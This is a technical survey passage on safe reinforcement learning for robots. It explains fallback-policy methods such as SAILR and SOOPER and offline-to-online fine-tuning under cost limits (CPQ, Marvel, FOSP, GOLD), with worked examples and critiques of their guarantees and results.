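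## Falling back on a conservative policy, with a guarantee

Recovery RL and FARL also hand control to a second policy when they predict danger, but neither has a proof that this policy keeps the robot safe. A proof becomes possible if the developer starts with a policy that is already safe, even if it is slow. For example, a delivery robot that creeps along a pavement earns little reward but rarely hits anything. The agent can try faster behaviour as long as it can still switch to the cautious policy in time.

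SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues introduced in January 2026, falls back on a cautious policy that comes from offline data or a simulator. An earlier method, SAILR, also used a fallback policy, but had a stricter rule for when to switch to it.

### SAILR compares each action with the fallback

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, designed SAILR for tasks in which a violation ends the useful part of a run, such as a walking robot that falls. The fallback $\hat\pi$ overrides a proposed action $a$ if

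$$Q_c(s,a) - Q_c(s,\hat\pi) > \eta$$

$Q_c(s,a)$ is the discounted probability of a violation if the robot takes action $a$ and then follows the fallback. $Q_c(s,\hat\pi)$ is the same probability if the fallback acts immediately. Suppose a fast step carries a 6% risk and braking carries 2%. With $\eta = 0.01$, the fallback takes over because the difference of 4 percentage points exceeds $\eta$. If the robot is already toppling and both risks are 95%, the agent keeps control because the fallback can't lower the risk. Recovery RL would hand over control in that state because it compares the total risk with a threshold.

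When the fallback takes over, SAILR records the run as if it had ended there with a reward of $-1$. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train on these shortened runs, and the agent learns to avoid actions that trigger the fallback. The aim is a policy that stays safe after the developer removes the fallback.

Each action the rule allows can add at most $\eta$ to the risk. If the risk estimates are exact, the agent's total risk during training therefore exceeds the fallback policy's by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. This bound is useful only when $\eta$ is very small. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a threshold of $\eta = 0.01$ allows an extra risk of 1, which rules nothing out because a probability cannot exceed 1. A threshold of 0.0001 allows an extra risk of 0.01.

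This safety can lower the agent's return. If the best policy would trigger the fallback with probability $P$, the learned policy's return can fall short of the best policy's by up to $2P/(1-\gamma)$, plus any error from imperfect training. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible return is 100, and $P = 0.05$ allows a loss of 10. More training doesn't necessarily reduce this loss, because the agent cannot explore beyond the point where the fallback interrupts it.

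Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a simulated point robot and a running robot, where it had far fewer violations during training than methods that solve a CMDP directly. One version for the running robot used a simple height rule to decide when to intervene. It had no violations in training, but its policy was consistently unsafe without the rule, so a lack of violations during training can be due entirely to the fallback. The policy was probably unsafe because the rule sometimes rejected every available action, so the agent could not learn which one to prefer.

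### SOOPER compares the whole episode with a budget

SAILR limits the extra risk of every action. SOOPER lets the agent take riskier actions than the fallback would, as long as the expected cost of the whole episode stays within the safety budget $d$. SOOPER needs a forecast of the cost the fallback would incur from any state, including states the agent has barely visited.

The forecast comes from a dynamics model that also estimates its own uncertainty. For each state and action, it predicts the next state $\mu_n(s,a)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$, where $n$ is the episode number. The theory treats every dynamics function $\tilde f$ with

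$$|\tilde f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n \sigma_n(s,a)$$

as possible. If the model predicts a speed of 1.0 m/s with an uncertainty of 0.05 and $\beta_n = 2$, the true average could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 m/s. In practice, the model is a group of neural networks, and the spread of their predictions serves as the uncertainty.

Finding the worst of all the possible dynamics functions would take too much computation. SOOPER instead simulates the fallback with the average prediction and adds a charge for uncertainty at every step:

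$$Q_{c,n}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \left(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\right)\right]$$

The simulation starts with the proposed action $a$ and then follows the fallback. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the resulting estimate is never below the fallback's worst possible cost.

Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost already incurred in the episode to the estimated future cost. The agent may act if

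$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c_\tau + \gamma^t Q_{c,n}(s_t,a_t) < d$$

Suppose the budget is 10, the discounted cost so far is 4, and the discount factor $\gamma^t$ is 0.8 (about 22 steps in, at $\gamma = 0.99$). If the pessimistic estimate of an action's future cost is 7, the total is $4 + 0.8 \times 7 = 9.6$, so the robot carries out the action. If the estimate is 8, the total is $4 + 0.8 \times 8 = 10.4$, so the fallback takes over. According to the safety proof, the fallback then keeps control until the episode ends, whereas Recovery RL returns control to the task policy once that policy's proposals look safe again.

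SAILR might have rejected the first action as well. If the fallback's own future cost were 3, the action would raise it by 4, and SAILR compares the two costs at every step and allows only small increases. SOOPER's rule lets the agent use the unused budget to improve performance.

### Why ending simulated episodes reduces reliance on the fallback

SOOPER repeats four steps:

1. The robot runs one episode under the switching rule.
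2. The dynamics model trains on all the data so far.
3. SOOPER recalculates the fallback's pessimistic cost with the new model.
4. The agent's policy trains in simulated episodes generated by the model.

The agent can try dangerous actions in simulation without harm, but a simulated episode ends as soon as the switching rule would switch to the fallback. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the fallback's return from that state.

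Suppose a short route would earn 30 points, but the rule interrupts it after 5, and the fallback earns another 12. A more careful route earns 25 without interruption. If the simulation let the agent finish the short route, training would favour it, and the real robot would keep getting 17. With the early ending, the short route is worth at most 17 in simulation too, so the agent learns the careful one.

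The ending does not by itself penalize the agent. If the fallback could earn 22 points after the interruption, the short route would be worth 27, and calling the fallback would be better. With SAILR's fixed reward of $-1$, the short route would be worth 4 in both cases. SOOPER's agent therefore learns to avoid the fallback only where it can safely do better.

Wendl and colleagues tested this by removing the early endings in two simulated tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart and driving a race car. Costs fell and the agent used the fallback less over time when the endings were kept, but costs stayed high when they were removed. Without the endings, the agent couldn't learn from the simulated training that the rule would interrupt it.

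The agent also needs the fallback less as it learns more about the environment. In the earlier example, the future cost of 8 might consist of a predicted cost of 5 plus 3 for uncertainty. If new data cuts the uncertainty term to 2, the total falls to 7 and the rule allows the action. To encourage the agent to collect such data, the method gives it a simulated reward bonus for visiting uncertain states, but the switching rule still keeps the robot away from them if the possible cost is too high. The robot can still learn about a forbidden action from nearby states and from the fallback's own behaviour, provided the dynamics are smooth enough for the model to generalise.

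On the cart task, the agent explored too little when the bonus was small and sacrificed reward to explore when it was large.

### What the two theorems state

The safety theorem covers the policy $\bar\pi_n$ that the robot actually runs, which combines the agent's policy with the switching rule. Under the assumptions discussed below, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J_c(\bar\pi_n) \le d \quad \text{for every episode } n = 1,\dots,N$$

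The expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. The probability $1-\delta$ is the chance that the model's uncertainty range always contains the true dynamics, not the chance that any particular episode stays within the budget.

Like any CMDP constraint, this limit applies to the average cost, so it doesn't rule out dangerous states. The switching rule also becomes more permissive late in an episode. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the discount factor after 230 steps is about 0.1, so an agent that has accumulated a cost of 4 may take an action whose pessimistic estimate of future cost is 50, since $4 + 0.1 \times 50 = 9$. Wendl and colleagues list constraints on particular states as future work.

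The proof in the revised version of the paper also seems to have a gap, because the agent can take more risk in lucky episodes while the unlucky ones still go over budget. Suppose the budget is 10 and, ignoring discounting, an action leads with equal probability to an empty road or a crowded one. The fallback would incur a cost of 5 on the empty road and 14 on the crowded one. The average is 9.5, so the rule allows the action. On the crowded road, the fallback takes over and incurs a cost of 14. On the empty road, the agent may take a riskier action with an expected total cost of 9.8. Every decision satisfies the rule, yet the average cost is $(14 + 9.8)/2 = 11.9$, which is over the budget.

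This can happen even with a perfect model and a fallback that is safe from the start. The proof bounds the cost of switching to the fallback by averaging over all possible outcomes of the previous action. But the robot tends to switch after bad outcomes, so the average underestimates the cost. The problem shrinks as the results of actions become more predictable, and disappears without randomness. SAILR's rule avoids it by comparing each action with the fallback in the current state, so earlier good luck doesn't let the robot take more risk.

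The second theorem limits regret, here the total shortfall in reward from the best policy that satisfies the constraint, $\pi_c^*$:

$$R(N) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(J_r(\pi_c^*) - J_r(\bar\pi_n)\right) \le \mathcal{O}\left(\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\,\sqrt{N}\right)$$

$\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics from that amount of data. If $\Gamma$ grows slowly, total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. SAILR's theorem covers only the final policy, so performance could be poor for a long period before the end of training.

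The regret bound is informative only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than the seventh root of $N$. If $\Gamma$ grew at that rate, $\Gamma^{7/2}$ would contribute another factor of $\sqrt{N}$, and the average shortfall allowed by the bound would never shrink. Smooth, simple dynamics can meet this condition, but complicated ones may not.

The bound also hides a constant that can be enormous. The proof assumes that the fallback's actions vary randomly with standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and one factor in the constant is $\exp(D^2/2\sigma_a^2)$, where $D$ is the width of the action range. For a single action between $-1$ and $1$ with $\sigma_a = 0.1$, this factor is $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$. The theorem therefore shows that learning eventually succeeds, but gives no useful bound on the number of episodes it will take.

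### Where the assumptions may fail

The safety theorem requires the fallback policy to satisfy the constraint from the usual starting states under every dynamics function consistent with the initial model. A developer can test this but may easily miss rare accidents. Suppose the fallback's ordinary cost is 6 per episode, but one episode in 200 includes a crash that adds 1,000. Its true average is 11, which exceeds a budget of 10. The chance of seeing no crash in 100 test episodes is $0.995^{100}$, or about 61%, in which case the measured average would be 6.

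The regret theorem also assumes that, in every state, the fallback's future cost is no higher than the best policy's. This assumption fails on a motorway, for example, if a cautious driver who always brakes is more likely to be hit from behind. When the assumption fails, SOOPER converges to the best policy it can reach while keeping the fallback available, which may be worse than the best safe policy overall.

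**Known smoothness.** The theorems assume that small changes in state or action cause only limited changes in the next state, reward and cost, and that the developer knows these limits. They also assume a known bound on the complexity of the dynamics. For a real robot, a developer would usually have to guess these numbers. Contact is especially difficult, because a gripper one millimetre from a glass behaves very differently from one touching it.

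The costs in the experiments also break the smoothness assumption. In the navigation task, the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard. In the race-car task, the cost of hitting an obstacle depends on the car's kinetic energy, so it jumps from zero to a large value if the car is moving fast. The experiments are still useful tests of the algorithm, but they do not meet the theorem's conditions.

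The guarantee requires **calibrated uncertainty**, meaning that the true dynamics lie within the model's predicted range for every state and action, including those absent from its training data. If every recording comes from a dry floor, the neural networks may closely agree on how the robot brakes on a wet floor and all be wrong. The uncertainty penalty would then be too small on wet floors. Wendl and colleagues found the estimates reliable in their experiments, and developers can recalibrate them on recorded data, but neither check covers conditions missing from the data.

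The charge $\lambda$ also shows how far the theory is from practice. The theorem sets it to

$$\lambda = \bar{C}\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta_N}{\sigma}$$

where $d_S$ is the number of state variables, $\sigma$ is the size of the random noise, and $\bar C$ depends on the largest possible cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $d_S = 4$, $\beta_N = 2$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\bar C = 1$, $\lambda$ is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 then adds about 6 to the estimated cost at a single step, and the fallback would take over almost immediately under a budget of 10. On the cart task, Wendl and colleagues treated $\lambda$ as a setting to vary. Larger values made it more reliable that the agent would stay within the constraint, and smaller ones gave higher rewards.

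The theory also assumes Gaussian noise, but this assumption seems to matter less. With uniform noise of up to 0.25 added to actions that range from $-1$ to $1$, SOOPER stayed within the constraint and didn't lose much performance.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with SAILR and with two standard CMDP methods that do not guarantee safety during training, CRPO and a primal-dual method. In the main experiments, they started every method from the same cautious policy. They generally measured cost as an average over 128 episodes and trained each method five times.

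| Test | Source of the cautious policy | Result for SOOPER |
|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid | A simulator with different dynamics | Within the constraint throughout on all five; at least about as good as any other method that stayed within it |
| Point robot that has to avoid hazards | Two million recorded transitions | Higher reward than the other methods, within the constraint |
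| Pole on a cart, seen through 64 × 64 pixel images | A simulator with different dynamics | Near-optimal reward, within the constraint |
| Physical race car | A simulator | About twice the original reward, within the constraint |
| Physical race car | 25,000 recorded transitions | Improved to near-optimal reward, within the constraint |

In the five simulated tasks, the two simulators differed in properties such as motor strength, friction and pole length. For the race car, the first simulator ignored how the tyres interact with the ground. These mismatches are realistic, and SOOPER's record is good evidence that the method can cope with moderate ones.

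The physical car had to reach a goal behind three tyres while receiving 60 commands a second, with delays in both its controls and its position measurements. In the last test in the table, an offline method that penalises uncertainty produced the cautious policy from about ten minutes of recorded driving. But the policy from the simulator was driving in those recordings, and it already drove carefully, so the test doesn't show that ten minutes of arbitrary driving would be enough.

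"Within the constraint" refers to average cost in all of these tests, so the results do not mean that the robots had no collisions.

SOOPER normally uses the cautious policy both as the fallback and as the starting point for the agent's policy, and one experiment tested these roles separately. The cautious policy had been trained to reach a goal with a radius of 0.3, and the agent had to reach a goal half that size, which is harder to find. When the cautious policy served only as the fallback and the agent learned from scratch, training did not converge within 200 episodes. When the agent started from the cautious policy but fell back on a simple braking rule, it satisfied the constraint but learned more slowly than with full SOOPER. Starting from the cautious policy was therefore essential for learning quickly, and a fallback that also makes progress towards the goal helped further.

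Another variant kept the switching rule but replaced the simulated training with CRPO. It also learned safely, but more slowly and with lower final rewards. This suggests that the switching rule provides most of the safety, while the early endings help the agent learn what it can do within that rule.

SOOPER also reached similar final performance from three policies with different levels of caution, which shows that an overcautious fallback need not limit the agent for long. But all three policies were safe, so the result is little evidence about a slightly unsafe fallback, which is the more worrying case for a developer who relies on limited data.

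### Other guarantees from 2026

In May 2026, Vignola and colleagues, a group that includes several of SOOPER's developers, took a different approach to uncertainty. They draw a finite set of possible dynamics models and require the policy to satisfy the constraint in all of them, so they don't need one large penalty for uncertainty. The agent explores under a constraint on uncertainty, without a reward bonus. They prove that, with high probability, the agent stays safe throughout learning, and they report good results in simulation and on real robots. The proof still needs regularity conditions, and the sampled models can protect the robot only if they represent the real environment's dangers.

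Gaussian processes are also slow to update, because the computation required grows with the cube of the number of data points. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) replaces them in an older safe-exploration algorithm with a simpler estimator that takes constant time to update. The modified algorithm expands the set of safe states more cautiously, so it needs more interactions. It also keeps the assumptions of the methods it builds on, so its guarantee is no easier to satisfy on a real robot.

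A developer without a cautious policy could train one online. *RECREG* (2026) trains a task policy and a backup policy at the same time, and the backup takes over when the risk is too high. Its analysis assumes that the backup is safe enough from every starting state. This is hardest to ensure early in training, when the backup has learned little. A policy learned from offline data can solve this early problem before online training begins.

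## Fine-tuning a safety-constrained policy after offline training

SOOPER needs a cautious policy before the robot starts to learn, and it keeps that policy unchanged as a fallback. A simpler plan is to train a policy on recorded data to respect a cost limit, then continue training the same policy online. Fine-tuning can ruin a good policy even when reward is the only objective. With a cost limit, the second critic, which estimates cost, can also be wrong, and the weight on the cost penalty can be far too high or too low.

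### How a multiplier sets the price of cost

Many safe learning algorithms use the Lagrangian method, which replaces the limit $d$ with a price $\lambda$, called the multiplier. The policy tries to maximise the following expression, while the multiplier moves to minimise it:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_c(\pi) - d\right)$$

After each policy update, the algorithm compares the policy's cost with the limit and adjusts the price at a rate $\alpha_\lambda$:

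$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \alpha_\lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\right)$$

Suppose a fast turn earns 10 points at a cost of 4, and a slow turn earns 7 at a cost of 1. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the fast turn is worth $10 - 0.5 \times 4 = 8$ and the slow one 6.5, so training favors the fast turn. Above $\lambda = 1$, it favors the slow one. Suppose also that the cost limit is 20, $\lambda$ starts at 0.5, and its learning rate is 0.01. An average cost of 60 raises $\lambda$ to 0.9, and a cost of 45 at the next update raises it to 1.15, so the policy switches to slow turns. If the cost then falls to 30, $\lambda$ still rises, to 1.25, and it starts to fall only when the cost drops below 20.

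Lagrangian methods adjust the weight on the safety cost during training, so the developer doesn't have to guess how to trade reward against cost. But the weight increases only after the policy exceeds the cost limit, so the method allows violations while it adjusts the weight. The weight also keeps rising while the cost is falling but still above the limit, which can make the agent overcautious for a while.

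### Respecting a limit with recordings alone

An agent training on recorded data can't run its policy to measure the safety cost, so it relies on a critic's estimate. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) describes Lagrangian training on recorded data as unstable in practice, with policies that oscillate or become so cautious that they earn almost no reward. Its method uses a bandit algorithm to learn from results which of a few fixed multipliers to use, instead of adjusting the multiplier continuously. Two multipliers were enough for strong results on a standard benchmark, and more than five brought little further gain.

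Constraints Penalized Q-learning, or CPQ, does without a price on cost altogether. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, treat every unfamiliar action as if it were unsafe. CQL lowers the reward ratings of such actions, whereas CPQ raises their cost ratings. Training has three parts:

1. A generative model of the recorded actions flags those actions of the policy that look unfamiliar. The cost critic trains on the usual Bellman error, with an extra term that pushes up the predicted cost of flagged actions until it is about 1.5 times the limit.
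2. The reward critic trains on a target that ignores the future value of any action whose predicted cost exceeds the limit:
$$y = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[m(s',a')\,Q_r(s',a')\right]$$
3. The policy maximises the reward critic's rating, again with a value of zero for any action over the limit.

The factor $m(s',a')$ is 1 if the predicted cost $Q_c(s',a')$ is within the limit $d$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the limit is 30 and the next action has a reward rating of 50. The target includes the full 50 if the predicted cost is 25, but none of it if the predicted cost is 35. Zero is pessimistic only because Xu and colleagues assume rewards are never negative. In a task with negative rewards, a forbidden action rated at zero could look better than a permitted one rated at $-5$.

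Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated walking and running robots. The cost was the torque applied to the joints, so the limit protected the motors but did not address falls. Half of the two million recorded transitions came from a policy that kept to the limit, and half from one that earned more reward but exceeded it. CPQ stayed within the limit and earned more reward than Lagrangian versions of two offline algorithms, BCQ and BEAR. The BEAR version had one multiplier for cost and another for distance from the data. These multipliers rose in turn as training alternated between the two constraints, until the reward had little effect on training.

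CPQ deliberately distorts its cost critic, and in the same paper Xu and colleagues report that the distorted critic did not work well with the ordinary Lagrangian update in early experiments. A developer who then trains a CPQ policy and its critics online with a Lagrangian algorithm is using this same combination.

### Why the policy stalls online

In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a CPQ policy with SAC-lag, the Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic. Before fine-tuning, the policy earned a reward of 166 at a cost of 11 in BallCircle, a simulated task with a cost limit of 20. After 100 policy updates, its reward had fallen to 55 and its cost to zero. After 500 updates, its reward was 177, while an agent that started from random networks had reached 242 at a cost of 11. Pre-training had therefore slowed learning,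 and the policy had left most of its allowed cost unused for a long time.

In Zhang and Guo's comparison of SSkP with other methods, CPQ similarly had the fewest violations but never learned a good policy. The FARL paper also reports low returns from fine-tuning a pre-trained policy with standard safe algorithms.

Chen and colleagues trace the failure partly to the critics. Most transitions in these data sets have no cost, so the cost critic learns to predict almost no cost for actions in the data. Offline training also inflates the predicted cost of actions outside the data. A Lagrangian update that relies on both estimates keeps the policy close to the data, even if better actions lie just outside it.

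They measured the errors with a rank correlation, which is 1 if a critic puts a set of state-action pairs in the right order and $-1$ if it reverses the order. They took the true order from simulated runs of the offline policy. On pairs from the BallCircle recordings, the reward critic scored $-0.39$ and the cost critic 0.17. In CarRun, another task, the scores were $-0.51$ and $-0.43$. The critics were unreliable even on recorded actions, which is worse than the usual problem of errors on unfamiliar actions.

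The multiplier causes a separate problem, which Chen and colleagues call Lagrange multiplier mismatch. CPQ does not produce a multiplier to start online training with, and one from another offline algorithm may be on the wrong scale. In BallCircle, the Lagrangian version of BEAR ended with a multiplier of about 1,500, while SAC-lag needed about 0.65 online. With a multiplier of 1,500, the policy rejects 10 extra points of reward if they add more than 0.007 to the expected cost. With 0.65, it would accept up to about 15 units of cost for them. Starting from zero does not work either, because the policy then ignores cost until the multiplier has risen enough.

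### Marvel's two repairs

Their method, Marvel, realigns the critics before the robot acts again. It freezes the offline policy $\pi_0$ and retrains both critics on the recordings without the offline penalties. The reward critic's target is

$$y = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_0}\left[Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi_0(a' \mid s')\right]$$

and the cost critic's has the same form, with $c$ in place of $r$ and a weight of its own. The logarithmic term raises both estimates where the offline policy is unsure what to do. The agent therefore has a reason to explore there, but also a warning. *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (2024) also re-evaluates the offline policy before online training, in tasks without a cost limit.

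After realignment, the correlations on recorded pairs in BallCircle rose to 0.83 for both reward and cost. From randomly chosen starting pairs, they reached 0.57 for reward and 0.36 for cost. In CarRun, the correlations from random pairs were only $-0.01$ and 0.13, so the critics' estimates were still almost no help in identifying which unfamiliar actions were good or dangerous. Chen and colleagues prove that the error shrinks with more training and data, provided the recordings cover the policy's behaviour reasonably well. They also found that the realigned critics' estimates for unfamiliar actions tend to be too optimistic. They welcome this because it encourages exploration, but it would also make accidents more likely on a real robot.

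Marvel therefore has to raise the price of cost quickly when the policy overspends. It does so with a PID rule, a standard controller from engineering that combines the present error, the accumulated error and the recent trend. With $e_t = J_c(\pi_t) - d$ as the overspend, the multiplier is

$$\lambda_t = \max\left(0,\; K_p\, e_t + I_t + K_d D_t\right), \qquad I_t = \max\left(0,\, I_{t-1} + K_i e_t\right)$$

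where $D_t$ is the recent rise in cost, or zero if the cost has fallen. The three gains $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ set how strongly each part counts, and Marvel smooths the costs in the first and last parts to reduce noise.

Suppose the limit is 20, the cost has just risen from 40 to 50, and $I_{t-1}$ is 0.05. With proportional, integral and derivative gains of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.01, the multiplier becomes $0.30 + 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.48$. The ordinary rule at the same rate of 0.001 would have reached only 0.08. If the cost then drops to 20, the multiplier returns to 0.08 because the proportional and derivative terms immediately fall to zero, so they stop penalizing the policy for a violation it has already corrected.

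Marvel also raises the gains $K_p$ and $K_i$ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers them when it is below. With fixed gains, the average cost came close to the limit, but individual readings often went well over it.

Neither realigning the critics nor using the PID rule was enough alone. With realigned critics but the ordinary Lagrange multiplier update, the cost took much longer to fall. The policy stalled much as before when the PID rule was used with the old critics. In BallCircle, the reward was 64 with only the cost critic realigned, 365 with only the reward critic realigned, 511 with both, and 604 once the logarithmic term was added.

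### Marvel's rewards and costs

The table gives reward and cost per episode in six simulated tasks, averaged over five runs. The cost limit is 20 in every task. "Early" means after a fifth of online training. "Direct fine-tuning" starts from the same policy and critics but skips realignment.

| Task | Offline policy | Marvel, early | Marvel, end | Direct fine-tuning, end | No pre-training, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
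| BallCircle | 166 / 11 | 580 / 19 | 604 / 20 | 177 / 19 | 242 / 11 |
| BallRun | 262 / 3 | 276 / 6 | 307 / 6 | 132 / 23 | 315 / 6 |
| CarCircle | 265 / 14 | 331 / 19 | 341 / 20 | 142 / 24 | 115 / 13 |
| CarRun | 544 / 72 | 538 / 17 | 548 / 18 | 391 / 17 | 294 / 7 |
| AntCircle | 4.0 / 39 | 4.0 / 0 | 5.6 / 1 | 1.3 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 113 / 17 | 1,344 / 19 | 1,545 / 20 | 974 / 15 | 1,074 / 29 |

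Marvel learned faster than direct fine-tuning. In BallCircle and CarCircle, it was near its best performance after about 20 updates, or 60 episodes. It also made the policies for CarRun and AntCircle safer. Both were well over the safety limit after offline training, which shows that training a policy offline to meet a limit doesn't ensure that it will.

Marvel's advantage over other approaches is less consistent. An agent without pre-training ended slightly ahead of it in BallRun. A constrained decision transformer, which is a larger offline model, came close to Marvel's final result in CarCircle without any online training, earning a reward of 329 at a cost of 18. After simple fine-tuning in HalfCheetah, it earned 1,537 at a cost of 4, which is almost Marvel's reward at a fifth of the cost. A stronger offline model may therefore remove part of the problem that Marvel solves.

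An average cost just below 20 can still mean many violations. BallCircle's 500 updates took 1,500 episodes, and an average cost of 19 over that many episodes adds up to 28,500. Marvel uses almost all of its budget in four of the six tasks, as a Lagrangian method is meant to do. It is up to the developer to decide whether the budget is acceptable.

Marvel also sometimes exceeded the cost limit during fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the cost may spike at the start. When they used BEAR instead of CPQ for the offline stage in CarRun, Marvel's cost was 60 after 100 updates, three times the limit, although they write that its cost stays below the limit in all environments. The cost had fallen to 19 by the end.

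One comparison includes the costs incurred during training, plotting the highest reward reached so far against the total cost so far. Marvel reached the highest reward for a given total cost. This is better evidence than final costs alone, but the highest reward may come from a policy that was over the cost limit at the time.

*Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) supports the diagnosis. It studies tasks without a cost limit and also finds that conservative values both stabilise fine-tuning and slow it. In tasks with a cost limit, instability can also cause accidents.

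In *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL*, Cai, Zhang and Wang (2026) use separate components for reward and safety. One learns to maximise reward and explores freely, while the other, a "guardian", changes its actions to ones that the safety rules allow. This avoids having to tune a penalty for safety violations, provided someone can write down the rules. Their main reported result is an average score of 3.02 on Atari games with little training data, 45% above earlier methods that mix offline and online data. The score measures how well the agent plays, not how many violations the guardian prevents.

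### FOSP weighs reward by the chance of staying safe

A multiplier gives safety the same weight in every state, although a robot should behave differently a centimetre from a wall than a metre from it. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) makes the balance between reward and safety depend on the state. Its robot sees through a camera and, as in FARL, learns a world model. The policy trains on both recorded runs and runs simulated in this model.

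FOSP estimates the probability $u(s)$ that the policy will commit no violation from state $s$ onwards. Cao and colleagues call this a reachability estimate, because it predicts whether the policy will reach an unsafe state. In offline training, the policy imitates each recorded action with a weight of

$$w = u\,e^{\beta_1 A_r} + (1-u)\,e^{-\beta_2 A_c}$$

$A_r$ and $A_c$ measure how much more reward and cost the action brings than the average action in that state. If $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 1$ and $u = 0.95$, a bold action with advantages of $+1$ for both reward and cost gets a weight of 2.6, and a cautious action with $-1$ for both gets 0.5. If $u = 0.1$, the weights are 0.6 and 2.5. Recovery RL uses a similar risk estimate to switch between two policies, whereas FOSP uses its estimate to shift one policy gradually from seeking reward to reducing cost.

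FOSP keeps the offline policy fixed when online training begins and adds a new policy beside it. Each policy proposes an action, and FOSP scores the proposals by predicted reward minus predicted cost, each divided by the largest possible total. It then picks one at random, strongly favoring the higher score. This resembles IBRL, except that FOSP also considers cost. A large enough predicted reward can still outweigh a high predicted cost, and the random choice sometimes selects the lower-scoring proposal.

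The simulated tests used five navigation tasks with hazards. The recordings consisted of 200 runs each from a safe policy, an unsafe one and a random one. The table shows reward and cost per episode before and after 500,000 steps of fine-tuning. SafeDreamer, which FOSP builds on, went through the same offline training and fine-tuning.

| Task | FOSP before | FOSP after | SafeDreamer before | SafeDreamer after |
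|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.7 / 1.4 | 21.5 / 0.2 | 12.7 / 1.5 | 19.2 / 0.02 |
| PointButton1 | 14.7 / 9.5 | 18.1 / 2.1 | 8.9 / 10.2 | 10.7 / 4.5 |
| PointPush1 | 4.0 / 18.1 | 13.2 / 0.1 | 1.3 / 17.8 | 10.3 / 0.12 |
| PointGoal2 | 8.1 / 7.5 | 13.5 / 0.23 | 3.6 / 8.6 | 12.7 / 0.3 |
| CarGoal2 | 10.1 / 1.6 | 14.5 / 0.07 | 6.9 / 0.7 | 9.8 / 0.09 |

FOSP earned more reward on every task. Its average cost after fine-tuning was also lower, 0.54 compared with 1.01, but that difference came entirely from PointButton1. The two methods were about equally safe on the other four tasks. Both had far lower costs than PPO-Lagrangian, a standard online algorithm, which still had an average cost of 27.7 after ten million steps and earned less than half of FOSP's reward.

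Cao and colleagues also report the average cost over all of training, which includes accidents that happened before the final policy was reached. This matters because the offline policy started PointPush1 with a cost of 18.

They also counted collisions on a real robot arm before, during and after fine-tuning. The arm had to reach a target past obstacles that were absent from the recordings. On one task, the share of attempts with a collision fell from 50% before fine-tuning to 40% during it and 20% afterwards, while success rose from 40% to 65%. On another, collisions fell from 60% to 40% and then 20%, and success rose from 20% to 50%. These changes took 40 gradient steps. Each percentage is based on 20 attempts, so the drop from 50% to 40% could be chance. The final collision rate of 20% is also still well above the "nearly zero" violations in the simulated tasks.

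### Guided Online Distillation and driving logs without collisions

FOSP controlled how many unsafe runs its training data included. When the data contained mostly safe runs, the final policy became aggressive and often violated the constraints, because the world model was trained on too few violations to predict them. Recordings of ordinary traffic also contain mostly safe driving, since collisions are rare.

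*Guided Online Distillation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from this gap. Its method, GOLD, uses the logs to teach competent driving, and the agent then learns about danger online, in a simulator where collisions can occur. GOLD also addresses the practical problem that the models that learn best from human driving are too slow to steer a car.

GOLD first trains a decision transformer, a large network that predicts the next action from the last 20 time steps. Besides states and actions, its input includes the reward still to come in the recorded run, so it can associate actions with good and bad outcomes. The transformer then serves as a fixed guide for a small network, which controls more and more of each episode, as in Jump-Start RL, until it acts without the transformer.

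Both policies add data to the same replay buffer, so a critic that tries to evaluate only the small one would learn inaccurate values. GOLD therefore uses IQL, which learns values from the actions in the buffer regardless of which policy chose them. For safety, GOLD adds the cost to the reward with a fixed weight. This avoids multiplier mismatch, but the developer must again guess how to weigh cost against reward.

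The benchmark results below show the reward and cost of the trained policies. CVPO, an online safe learning algorithm, and IQL both started without recordings.

| Task | Large guide | IQL | CVPO | GOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle | 450 / 40.4 | 631 / 17.5 | 503 / 7.4 | 688 / 3.2 |
| Car-Gather | 7.1 / 0.38 | 10.3 / 0.23 | 10.2 / 0.18 | 14.0 / 0.14 |
| Point-Goal | 24.1 / 15.2 | 31.6 / 10.5 | 32.1 / 8.5 | 33.9 / 8.3 |
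| Point-Button | 27.8 / 17.3 | 35.1 / 8.4 | 38.2 / 7.5 | 44.8 / 6.5 |

The small network ended up more capable and safer than its guide. The guide had high costs even though it learned from expert agents that met the cost requirements. On Point-Goal, GOLD's lead over CVPO was well within the spread between runs. The guide's quality mattered too. When GOLD used a cloned policy as its guide in Car-Circle, it earned no more than IQL did without a guide, though its cost was somewhat lower.

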